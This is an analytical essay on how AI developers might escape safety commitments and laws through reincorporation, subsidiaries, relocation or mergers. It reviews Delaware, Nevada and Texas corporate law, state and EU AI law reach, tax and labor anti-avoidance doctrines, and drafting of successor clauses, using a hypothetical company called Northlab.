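In January 2024, a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk told other companies to "never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Is “DExit” real?*, 2026), and Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

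Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* reports that 33 public companies worth at least $250 million left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five moved in. Thirty-three is small compared with the 3,579 US-headquartered listed companies of that size. Twelve of the departures came in the first half of 2026, seven to Texas and five to Nevada. Delaware's share of new listings rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026.

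Half of the twelve companies that left in 2026 had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes. Two of those six needed only written consent, without a shareholder meeting, and the other four won between 70% and 94% of the vote. The six companies without such a shareholder won between 50% and 63%. Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker, proposed a move to Texas and won only 31%. A founder with voting control can therefore treat reincorporation as a formality, but a company with dispersed owners has to persuade them.

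Tripadvisor's chairman, Greg Maffei, held 43% of the votes. The company told shareholders that one purpose of moving to Nevada was to get the state's lower standards for directors and controlling shareholders. Very few minority shareholders voted in favor, but Maffei's votes carried the proposal. In February 2024, Laster ruled that the move might have to pass Delaware's strictest test, under which the people who approved a transaction must prove that it was entirely fair.

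On 4 February 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in *Maffei v. Palkon* (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval*). The court held that protection from hypothetical future lawsuits was too speculative a benefit to count as a conflict of interest. Courts will therefore normally defer to a board's decision to reincorporate.

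The deference applies only if the board acts on a "clear day", when no lawsuit is pending or threatened against the directors or controlling shareholder and they are not planning a particular transaction that the new law would protect. If Northlab moved to Nevada a month before licensing the High model to Newlab, and its founder had already planned the license, the move could face the stricter test. The trustees would need evidence of the plan, and the founder has good reason not to write it down. Weinstein and colleagues point out that courts have not settled how explicit a threatened lawsuit or planned transaction must be to trigger the stricter test.

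### How Delaware changed its own law

The rules can also change for a company that stays in Delaware. In March 2025, after Meta and other companies had considered leaving, the state enacted Senate Bill 21, which made transactions between a company and its controlling shareholder much easier to defend in court.

Previously, a controlling shareholder who wanted to avoid the fairness test needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either is enough, except when the controller is taking a listed company private. The law also narrowed shareholders' access to company records, and under it nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder.

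A license of Northlab's best model to its sister company, Newlab, is a transaction with the founder, who controls both. If two disinterested directors on a committee approve it in good faith and with full information, shareholders can get neither damages nor the more useful remedy, an injunction, for breach of the directors' duties.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the new rules, including their application to older disputes, in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*). In June, a lower court ruled in *Ayers v. Foley* that directors who count as independent under stock exchange rules get a "heightened" presumption that they have no conflict.

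The protection has limits. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* describes *Dodiya v. Franklin*, an August 2026 decision on the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands to an investment vehicle controlled by its chief executive's father. The board knew the chief executive had leaked confidential information to the buyer but still let him see material about the sale. The judge found that, on the facts alleged, the board had been too reckless to qualify for protection, and that the company had misinformed shareholders before their vote. The judge still dismissed the claims against the five outside directors.

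### What event studies find

An event study compares a company's share price after some news with the price a statistical model predicts it would have had without the news. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) used this method to compare the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere when Delaware announced Senate Bill 21. The Delaware companies lost 1.4% relative to the others, or about $700 billion. Those with more than one class of shares did 2.3% worse than other Delaware companies.

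*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (Dolgoff and Duarte-Silva, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) found no discernible effect from the same law. The values of the two groups of companies moved alike. The US stock market peaked the day after Khoo and Tallarita's event date and then fell sharply, so the choice of dates and comparison companies could matter a lot. The larger loss among companies with powerful insiders is harder to explain as a general market movement, and it is the best evidence that investors disliked the law.

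The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) measured 47 reincorporation announcements and found an average change of −0.22%, statistically no different from zero. This result rules out very little, because the sample was too small to reliably detect an average effect below about 1.1% and the dates for 30 of the 49 companies had not yet been verified.

Nevada has a longer record. In 2017, it passed a law confirming that directors need not put shareholders first and giving directors more protection from lawsuits. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) compared Nevada companies with others for two years before and after the change, and found that the Nevada companies' market value fell by more than 4% relative to the cost of their assets. This contradicts an older view, summarized in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase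 Shareholder Value?* (Eldar, 2017), that there was no convincing evidence of harm to share prices.

Nevada's approach could in principle help a safety commitment, because directors who delay a profitable launch over a model's dangers have less to fear from investors. But Bennett and colleagues found that the companies' environmental and social performance, board attendance and board independence all got worse. The law protected careful and careless directors equally, and the directors did not use their freedom to benefit outsiders. However, none of these studies measured product safety.

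### SpaceX as a Texas company

SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after the Tesla pay ruling and two years before it bought xAI, so it cannot have moved to escape xAI's safety framework.

The move still affects anyone who hopes shareholders will hold SpaceX to a safety promise. Musk already controls shareholder votes. SpaceX says that its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and that Musk can choose those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Other shareholders who object would have to sue, and Texas law governs their claims against directors.

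Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla is among the companies that have adopted such a rule, according to SMU Corporate Governance Initiative. At the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX listed, a 3% threshold would be:

3% × $1.77 trillion ≈ $53 billion

Very few investors could own that much. By comparison, Delaware lets a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a listed PBC sue over the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit. Texas lets each company choose whether to set an ownership threshold, so a reader assessing a Texas company should check its charter and bylaws for one.

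Texas incorporation does not change the duties that xAI LLC, a Nevada company, has under its published framework. It also does not affect what California, New York or the EU can require of the business that supplies Grok.

### OpenAI's reported talk of leaving California

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) called the move a "last-ditch" option. About $19 billion of funding was at stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quoted OpenAI's reply that it was "proud to be a California-based company" and had "no plans to leave".

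Leaving California would have given OpenAI little legal protection. Its nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general could still have objected. California's attorney general could also have asked a court to stop charitable assets from leaving the state, and a hurried departure would have strengthened the case for such an order.

The political leverage was greater. OpenAI employed thousands of people in San Francisco, and no state official wants to be blamed for losing the best-known company in AI. Seven weeks after the report, the California Attorney General announced OpenAI's qualified promise to stay as one of the concessions the state had won, even though OpenAI had denied planning to leave.

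Altman wrote that he had told California's attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. No public document shows that California weakened a safety term to keep the company. But a regulator that counts a company's presence as a concession has less room to demand other concessions, so drafters should keep promises about location separate from promises about safety.

### Whether AI laws reach a developer based elsewhere

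Suppose Northlab moves all its staff and computers to Singapore and is large enough to meet every threshold in the American and European laws.

| What Northlab does with its new model | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells it in the place concerned | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Sells it only in other places | Applies as written, but open to challenge | Does not apply | Normally does not apply |
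| Uses it only inside the company, in Singapore | Internal-use duties apply as written, but open to challenge | Does not apply | Normally does not apply |

SB 53 has the broadest wording. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definitions of "frontier developer" and "deploy" do not mention California. Read literally, the law requires Northlab to publish a transparency report even if it releases the model only in Asia. Northlab must also send California regular summaries of the risks from using the model internally.

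Enforcing this would be difficult because a California court needs some connection between Northlab and the state before it can hear a case, and the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised most of those pigs in other states. That ruling helps California regulate a model sold to Californians much more than one that is never available to them.

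New York's RAISE Act is worded more narrowly, covering models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that this could protect the law from a constitutional challenge. The wording also creates a gap, because the test applies to each model separately. Northlab could sell an old model in New York and keep a more dangerous one in Singapore, and only the old one would be covered. But if Northlab kept a New York office whose engineers used the more dangerous model, that model would arguably be operating there in part.

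The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northlab never supplies the model in the EU, these duties normally don't apply, unless its internal use counts as placing the model on the market under the Commission's guidelines.

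Companies do withhold models because of EU rules. In 2024, Meta kept new Llama models that could process images out of the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. This kept those models from most European users, which may be what a cautious regulator wants. But withholding a model from the EU doesn't protect Europeans if the model is dangerous when its developer uses it internally, since an AI agent running in Singapore can attack a computer in Paris.

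A company can close this gap more easily than a state can. Its commitment can cover every model it trains or uses, in any country, and constitutional limits on state power do not apply to a voluntary promise.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress can free a developer from a state law through pre-emption, even if the developer doesn't move. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

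SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stood in early December 2026 because Congress had not overridden them. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC's claim about the president is well founded, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Its claim about agencies is less certain, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency that authority.

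The most detailed proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release on 4 June. The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, probably including the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

In exchange, the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken oversight, because strict audits could be more effective than California's reporting duties. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

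Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, but says a federal standard is possible.

Until Congress decides, a drafter should avoid a promise merely to comply with SB 53, because it might require nothing if Congress suspended that law. The drafter should instead set out the duties in full and specify that they continue if the law lapses. OpenAI's agreement with California is probably less exposed, because it is based on charity law rather than a law about AI development.

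### Whether safety rules drive developers away

Companies reincorporate to reduce their legal exposure, and Tripadvisor admitted doing so. In these cases, though, the exposure was to shareholder lawsuits. Jetley and Mulford's list of departures includes oil, retail and software companies, but no company whose main business was training frontier models.

Companies have also used the prospect of leaving as an argument against safety laws. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that a California bill, SB 1047, could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving. The governor vetoed the bill, citing other reasons. After California enacted a less strict bill, SB 53, in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

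Skilled staff are one reason for a company to stay in a jurisdiction. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, then opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2023. SpaceX's headquarters is in Starbase, Texas, but its listing documents still gave an address in Hawthorne, California, for two executives.

An AI company can move its people if the reward is large enough. In 2025, the startup Manus moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore, which made it easier to work with American investors and technology. Manus had only around a hundred employees, so its move is weak evidence that a company with thousands could do the same.

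Customers tie a company to a jurisdiction more firmly, because a developer that leaves a state usually still wants to sell there. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017 and for years claimed to have no headquarters. But it kept serving Americans, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion.

A developer could move its training out of a law's reach while its staff and customers stayed where they were, and outsiders might not notice. An engineer in San Francisco can start a training run in another state or country without leaving the office. The choice of location is limited because data centers take years to build and US export controls restrict where the best chips can go, but OpenAI and its partners have been building a large data center in Abu Dhabi.

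On this evidence, developers are more likely to reincorporate or shift computing elsewhere than to move their staff en masse. Developers stayed after SB 53, but this is only weak reassurance, because that law mostly requires them to publish documents and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Nobody has yet tested how they would respond to a law that could stop them from using their best model.

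## Telling an evasion from an ordinary reorganisation

Companies split, merge and move for many reasons, and the paperwork for escaping a commitment can look the same as that for a routine financing. A judge, trustee or auditor can ask why the company did the deal (a purpose test) or what the deal changed (an effect test). Tax and labor law have used both tests for decades, often in the same case.

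### Business purpose in US tax law

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The law did not tax shares that owners received in a corporate reorganisation, so she arranged one.

On 18 September, Gregory set up a new Delaware company, Averill Corporation. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and passed the shares to her, and she immediately sold them for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which meant a much smaller tax bill.

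In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court ruled against the taxpayer, Gregory, even though every step of her reorganisation complied with the wording of the statute. Lawyers cite the case for the business purpose test, under which a deal needs some reason besides saving tax. But the court set Gregory's motive aside and looked at "what actually occurred": a company existed for six days and did nothing except pass on some shares. Trustees who cannot read a founder's emails could similarly argue from dates and inactivity.

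In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), a Second Circuit decision that the Supreme Court upheld, Judge Learned Hand accepted that judges have less room to interpret a statute the more detailed it is. A safety framework with thirty pages of definitions may therefore be harder to apply to an unforeseen scheme than a short promise with a clear aim.

Since 2010, the US tax code has used a test of both effect and purpose. Where the test is relevant, a deal must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax reason for it.

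### Treating several steps as one

Under the step transaction doctrine, US courts can treat formally separate steps as a single deal. They use three versions of the test:

- **Binding commitment:** did the parties have to complete the later steps once they had taken the first?
- **End result:** did they intend the final outcome from the start?
- **Mutual interdependence:** would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?

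In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company orally agreed to sell its apartment building, but its lawyer then warned of a large tax bill. The company distributed the building to its two shareholders, who sold it to the same group of buyers on nearly the same terms. The Supreme Court taxed the company as the real seller.

Five years later, in *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.*, the court accepted a very similar sequence. The shareholders openly wanted to avoid the tax, but the company had refused to sell and they had negotiated the sale themselves. The two outcomes differed because of who made the bargain, so a few conversations can decide such a case.

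The doctrine can also help a company, as it did in the tax treatment of SpaceX's two-step purchase of xAI.

Northlab's framework does not forbid creating a subsidiary or transferring a model. A reviewer who judged each step separately would find nothing wrong until a company not bound by the framework released the model. Together, the steps amount to Northlab's group releasing the model without the safeguards.

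### The UK's double reasonableness test

The UK has had a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) since 2013. It can apply to any arrangement that has a tax advantage as one of its main purposes. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's general anti-abuse rule* calls this a low threshold, so which arrangements the rule catches depends mostly on a further requirement, that the arrangement be abusive. HMRC, the UK tax authority, has to prove that it is.

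According to HMRC's *Information about the General Anti-Abuse Rule*, an arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks an arrangement is unreasonable must still allow it if a reasonable person could disagree.

HMRC must normally ask an advisory panel for an opinion before it uses the rule. Courts must take the opinion into account but need not follow it, as Tax Adviser explains.

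Two of the GAAR Advisory Panel's opinions concern a tax that companies pay when their owners borrow from them and do not repay in time. In the earlier case, a director owed his company about £1.8 million. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR close company loan scheme*, he set up a company in Guernsey that issued about £2 million of shares, which he never paid for. He then used the new company to repay the loan on paper. The panel found this unreasonable in its *Opinion Notice* (2020).

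In the later case, "Company Z" lent its majority shareholder £10.8 million over several years. Shortly before the tax fell due, he repaid Company Z with money he had borrowed from its subsidiary. The panel found that the arrangement "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law, but still called it reasonable in April 2022, according to Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time*. The subsidiary had charged a commercial rate of interest, and the panel saw no contrived steps. It also thought the law's failure to cover loans from group companies was too "big and obvious" a gap for the GAAR to fill.

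The shareholder later repaid the subsidiary with another loan from Company Z, but the panel found no evidence that he had planned this from the start. The accountancy firm BKL (2022) thought evidence of repeated loans like this would probably have changed the result.

Company Z's case shows that a general clause may not repair a badly drafted commitment. A panel that reasoned the same way might refuse to correct Northlab's failure to mention affiliates because the omission was so obvious.

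### Principal purpose in tax treaties

Countries sign tax treaties so that two governments do not tax the same income. An investor from a country without a treaty may set up a company in a country that has one, just to get the treaty's benefits. Since 2018, many treaties have included a principal purpose test to stop this. Under the test, a government can refuse a benefit if it can reasonably conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the deal's principal purposes, unless granting it would fit the treaty's purpose.

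An Indian tribunal applied the test in December 2024 to SC Lowy, a Luxembourg investment company with a Cayman Islands owner. India's tax authority argued that SC Lowy had no commercial reason to exist. The tribunal disagreed, because the company had operated since 2015, paid for offices and professional advice, and held only 13.9% of its investments in India. Wolters Kluwer's *Lowy* notes that the tribunal relied on objective facts instead of the owners' intentions. The outcome is less clear for a company with no real activity of its own and 80% of its investments in the country concerned.

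A purpose test also has to be in force. KPMG's *India* (2025) reports that in August 2025 another Indian tribunal refused to apply one in an aircraft-leasing case because India had never formally notified the test's inclusion in its treaty with Ireland.

The fullest recent discussion is in the Court of Appeal's *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026). A Cayman company was entitled to interest from the British arm of the failed bank Lehman Brothers. The UK would have kept 20% of the interest as tax, so the company sold its claim. The buyer, an Irish investment company called Burlington, could pay more for the claim because it expected an exemption under the UK–Ireland tax treaty.

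| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest, before tax | £90.7 million |
| Interest after 20% tax | £72.6 million |
| Price Burlington paid | £83.55 million |

HMRC argued that obtaining the exemption must have been a main purpose, because Burlington would have lost money without it. The court ruled for Burlington. The treaty's purpose was to give Irish residents this exemption, and Burlington was an established business that had bought interests in 443 Lehman claims. It had also negotiated at arm's length with a seller it did not control.

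The judges added that the treaty's anti-abuse clause would plainly have applied if the seller had created its own Irish subsidiary, given it the claim and taken the money back. The clause predates the principal purpose test, but according to KPMG's *Treaty relief and purpose tests*, the judges' reasoning is relevant to both.

The judgment also explains how courts find a purpose that nobody admits to. Courts treat some results as purposes because they are so bound up with the action, although an effect is not automatically a purpose, even if it is inevitable. In an earlier case, a barrister said she bought sober clothes only because the court required them. The judges held that she had also bought them to be warm and decent, whether or not she had thought about it.

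AI developers often say they must keep up with their competitors, and British judges have dealt with a similar argument. In *Fisher v HMRC*, a family moved its telephone betting business to Gibraltar after a competitor went there for the lower betting duty. The family said it was trying to save the business. In 2021, the Court of Appeal held that saving the business and avoiding the duty were inseparable, so avoidance was a main purpose. The Supreme Court later reversed this on other grounds. The *Burlington* judges found *Fisher* hard to reconcile with a more lenient case from the 1960s and did not choose between them.

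### Alter egos and continuity in labor law

An employer can close a unionized company and open another one without a union. US labor law treats the new company as the old one's alter ego if little has changed except the name. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces union rights, compares the two companies':

- ownership
- management and supervision
- business purpose and operations
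- equipment
- customers.

No single factor settles the question. An alter ego takes on all the old company's labor obligations, including its union contract.

Appeals courts disagree about whether the board must also prove that the owner meant to escape the union. In *Alkire v. NLRB* (1983), the Fourth Circuit asked whether the old employer could reasonably have foreseen a benefit from eliminating its labor obligations. This test is a useful compromise for a safety commitment, because trustees can more easily prove what a founder could foresee than what the founder wanted.

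A genuine sale usually falls outside the alter ego test. In *Howard Johnson Co. v. Detroit Local Joint Executive Board* (1974), Howard Johnson took over a restaurant and motor lodge from an unrelated family and hired only 9 of the family's 53 employees. The Supreme Court found that the company was not a disguised continuation of the old employer and did not make it arbitrate under the old union contract.

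The substantial continuity test looks more at the work than at the owners. In *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987), a former executive of a closed textile company and one of that company's customers started a new business in the same plant. When the new company had filled its first shift, 36 of the 55 workers came from the old one. The Supreme Court considered whether the jobs, working conditions, supervisors, production process, products and customers were the same. It found enough continuity even though the plant had been closed for months, and nobody had to prove intent to escape the union.

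The company in *Fall River* had to bargain with the union, as Burns did, but did not inherit the old contract. Labor law thus binds a company to all of the old employer's obligations only if it is really the same employer, or its "alter ego". An independent company that continues the work has a lighter duty. A safety commitment could similarly bind an alter ego to the whole framework, and require an independent buyer to keep the existing safeguards running until a reviewer has assessed the buyer's own.

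### How often authorities use the UK rule, and how often they win

The UK panel has nearly always agreed with HMRC. Stride (2018), in *General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel*, told Parliament that all twelve opinions published by then were in HMRC's favor. *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* (Stein, 2022) reports that Company Z's was the first published opinion for a taxpayer, after twenty for HMRC, so HMRC had won about 95% of the first 21. The panel also found against taxpayers in two 2026 opinions, one on inheritance tax (HMRC, *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026*, 2026) and one on disguised pay (HMRC, *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026*, 2026).

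These figures make the rule look stronger than it may be. HMRC chooses which cases to refer and publishes only the opinions it can anonymize, according to its *Tax avoidance* (2017). Most of the schemes were also blatant. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80% of 19 published opinions were about contrived employment schemes.

HMRC may not need the rule even when the panel supports it. The panel's first opinion, in July 2017, was about a company that rewarded two directors with £300,000 of gold bullion, which they sold at once. When the dispute reached the First-tier Tribunal in *Wired Orthodontics Limited v HMRC* (2023), HMRC raised the GAAR only as a fallback in case its other arguments failed. The tribunal held that the directors had received taxable earnings under the ordinary rules.

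Stride (2019) confirmed in *General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel* that HMRC had charged no GAAR penalties by April 2019. The rule may still have deterred people from trying such schemes, but these figures cannot measure that.

### Purpose tests against effect tests

A purpose test can cover a scheme that no drafter foresaw, because it does not depend on a list of forbidden transactions. But it requires proof of intent, and most deals have several purposes. Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* warns that taxpayers and HMRC can come to apply purpose tests in opposite ways, which creates "real uncertainty". Litigation is also slow. Burlington bought its claim in early 2018 and won in the Court of Appeal in April 2026, and an AI model would be out of use before a dispute of that length ended.

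An outsider can apply an effect test more quickly, by comparing the situation before and after the deal, but it also catches innocent people. If lost tax had been enough to defeat Burlington, any seller who owed the tax would have had trouble selling to a buyer who didn't owe it. The tribunal that first heard the case warned of an "enormous impact" on the debt market.

This objection is weaker for safety duties, because a subsidiary caught by mistake only has to keep safeguards that the model already had, whereas a taxpayer loses money. The burden is heavier for an unrelated buyer with good safeguards of its own, which might have to run both sets of safeguards for a while.

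It therefore makes sense to use an effect test to decide whether the duty follows the model, and to consider purpose only when setting penalties. Trustees could then win without proving bad faith, as creditors can under fraudulent transfer law. They would need evidence of a plan only to remove a director or claim damages.

### Two Northlab subsidiaries

Suppose Northlab creates two wholly owned subsidiaries. It transfers assets to each in return for shares, so the two deals have the same legal form. The safety framework names only Northlab.

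Northlab Cloud receives the company's computers. Lenders have offered $3 billion secured on the chips and want the chips held in a separate company, out of reach of Northlab's other creditors. Northlab Research receives 80 researchers and the weights of the newest model, two weeks before Northlab is due to rate the model High. A month later, Northlab Research releases the model without the listed safeguards. The founder says researchers wanted shares in a smaller company.

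| Fact | Northlab Cloud | Northlab Research |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After nine months of talks with lenders | Two weeks before the rating, with no earlier plans |
| Staff | Shares managers and engineers with Northlab | Shares managers and engineers with Northlab |
| Control of the weights | Northlab holds the encryption keys and can cut off access | The subsidiary has its own copy and decides who uses it |
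| Safeguards | The same filters and monitoring continue | They stop when the model moves |

The timing looks damning, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If Northlab rates six models a year, the two-week periods before the ratings cover:

6 × 14 days = 84 days, or about 23% of the year

Nearly one in four innocent deals would fall in one of these periods by chance. The lack of any earlier plan for Northlab Research is stronger evidence of evasion than the timing, because a real financing or recruitment project involves months of drafts and meetings.

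Shared staff does not distinguish the two deals. It shows that each subsidiary continues part of Northlab's business, and since they also have the same owner, both might count as alter egos. That status would require almost no change at Northlab Cloud, because it already runs the safeguards.

The decisive facts are who controls the weights and whether the safeguards still apply. Before the second deal, nobody could use a High model without the listed safeguards unless Northlab broke its promise, but afterward the public could do so without any breach. An effect test identifies this as an evasion even if the founder's story about researchers is true.

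A purpose test gives a less certain result. Northlab Cloud passes easily because the lenders' demand explains the deal. Northlab Research has real staff and work, so it is not an empty shell like Averill. Trustees would do better to compare it with the Irish subsidiary that the *Burlington* judges imagined, because Northlab controls both sides and created the company to receive one asset. They could also use *Fisher* to answer a claim that the founder was only trying to keep up with competitors.

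The case would be harder if Northlab had created the research subsidiary two years earlier for drug discovery and then given it the High model. The subsidiary's creation would be innocent, so the reviewer should examine the transfer of the model instead. If the subsidiary kept the safeguards at first and dropped them six months later, Northlab could argue, as in Company Z's case, that it had not planned the later step. An effect test would apply on the day the safeguards stopped, regardless of what Northlab had planned.

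## Writing successor, affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses

Northlab's trustees can rely on an effect test only if Northlab has agreed to one in writing. A general clause alone is risky because a reviewer might refuse to use it to repair an obvious omission, as the UK panel did in Company Z's case. Northlab therefore needs specific clauses for the exits its drafters can foresee and a general clause for the rest. In the sample wording, a "covered model" is any model that has, or may have, High capability.

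### Merger wording

The trustees can veto changes to Northlab's promise, but a merger can eliminate the promise without formally changing it. The veto should say so:

> Without the trustees' written consent, Northlab may not change, repeal or end the effect of this promise or of the trustees' powers, whether by merger, consolidation, division, conversion, reincorporation, transfer of assets or any other means.

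Delaware courts have decided who gets to vote on a merger by looking for words like these. In 1989, Time was buying Warner Communications. Chris-Craft and its subsidiary held Warner's Series B preferred stock, and Warner needed approval from two-thirds of that class to "amend, alter or repeal" its charter in a way that harmed the holders. Time planned to merge a subsidiary into Warner and replace the Series B shares with Time preferred stock. For the purposes of the case, both sides assumed that this would harm the holders.

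In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery still denied the shareholders a vote. The judge reasoned that the merger itself harmed them by converting their shares, and that the charter amendment was only a routine change that followed from the merger. Another charter clause gave the class a vote on certain mergers, which suggested that the drafters had not meant it to vote on all of them.

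Avatex, a company in financial trouble, tried something similar in 1998. It created a subsidiary, Xetava, and announced that Avatex would merge into Xetava, which would then take the Avatex name. Preferred stockholders would lose their special rights and receive about 73% of the new company's ordinary shares. They objected that their preferred shares represented all of Avatex's value.

Avatex's charter gave one class, the First Series, a vote on any "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" that harmed it. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that two-thirds of that class had to approve a merger that would eliminate the charter. The court reasoned that a consolidation always produces a new company with a new charter, so the drafters must have meant to cover deals in which the old charter disappears. It therefore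 rejected Avatex's argument that the clause applied only if Avatex survived the merger with an amended charter.

Avatex had another class of preferred stock, the Series A, whose terms lacked the extra words, so under the court's reasoning it had no vote on the same merger. The First Series won on the wording alone. The judges did not consider whether merging with an empty shell was fair or had a business purpose.

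Investors still leave the words out. Business Law Today describes investors caught this way as "Benchmarked", after a 2002 case brought by the venture capital firm Benchmark. According to the Delaware court's opinion, a merger and a $50 million financing would cut the junior preferred holders' stake from about 29% to 7% without their approval, and the judge refused to stop the deal.

The same problem arises when a company reincorporates. In 2024, a Delaware judge held that The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, could convert into a Nevada corporation without the supermajority its charter required for amendments. Syfert's *Warner Commun. v. Chris-craft Indus., 583 A.2d 962 (Del. Ch. 1989)*, a list of later rulings that cite *Warner*, quotes the judge comparing the two charters' wording. This is why Northlab's clause names conversion and reincorporation.

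OpenAI's Class N terms contain similar merger wording, but the California Attorney General's memorandum limits that approval right to changes that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the nonprofit as holder of those shares. OpenAI could argue that the right doesn't cover a merger that affects all shareholders equally, though the nonprofit's separate right to approve a sale of the company would probably still apply.

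Even a well-worded merger clause fails if the class of shares it protects can be eliminated first. Mary's Gone Crackers, a food company, had given its Series B holders a veto over charter changes "whether by merger, recapitalization or otherwise", according to a Delaware court opinion. Another clause let holders of a majority of all the preferred stock convert every preferred share into ordinary stock. In 2012, the judge held that the majority could use this clause without the Series B holders' consent, so the Series B holders lost their veto when their shares were converted.

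Northlab should therefore give the trustees a single share of a special class, and state that nobody can convert, redeem or cancel it without their consent. It could also require their consent to every merger. That would avoid arguments about whether a deal harms the promise, but it would let the trustees hold up mergers that have nothing to do with safety.

### Successor clauses

Merger wording protects the promise inside Northlab. A successor clause deals with the company that receives Northlab's models.

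Bond investors have long faced the risk that a borrower will transfer its business and leave the debt behind. Most bond contracts therefore forbid the borrower from merging or transferring "substantially all" of its assets unless the successor company takes on the debt.

In *Sharon Steel v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (1982), a US appeals court considered what "substantially all the assets" means when a company sells itself in pieces. UV Industries had sold its electrical business to one buyer and its oil and gas properties to another. Sharon Steel bought what was left and wanted to take over UV's debt, which carried a low interest rate. The court held that Sharon had not bought substantially all the assets, because UV had already sold important businesses under the same liquidation plan. Sharon therefore could not take over the debt, and the bondholders were entitled to repayment.

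Bondholders did worse when the sales were spread out. Liberty Media, a US media group, separated four sets of businesses between 2004 and 2011. A bondholder argued that together they amounted to substantially all of Liberty's assets. In 2011 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to treat the deals as one, because each had its own business reason and Liberty had not planned them as a series. A seller that acts slowly, or keeps its plans out of writing, can therefore transfer most of a business without triggering the clause.

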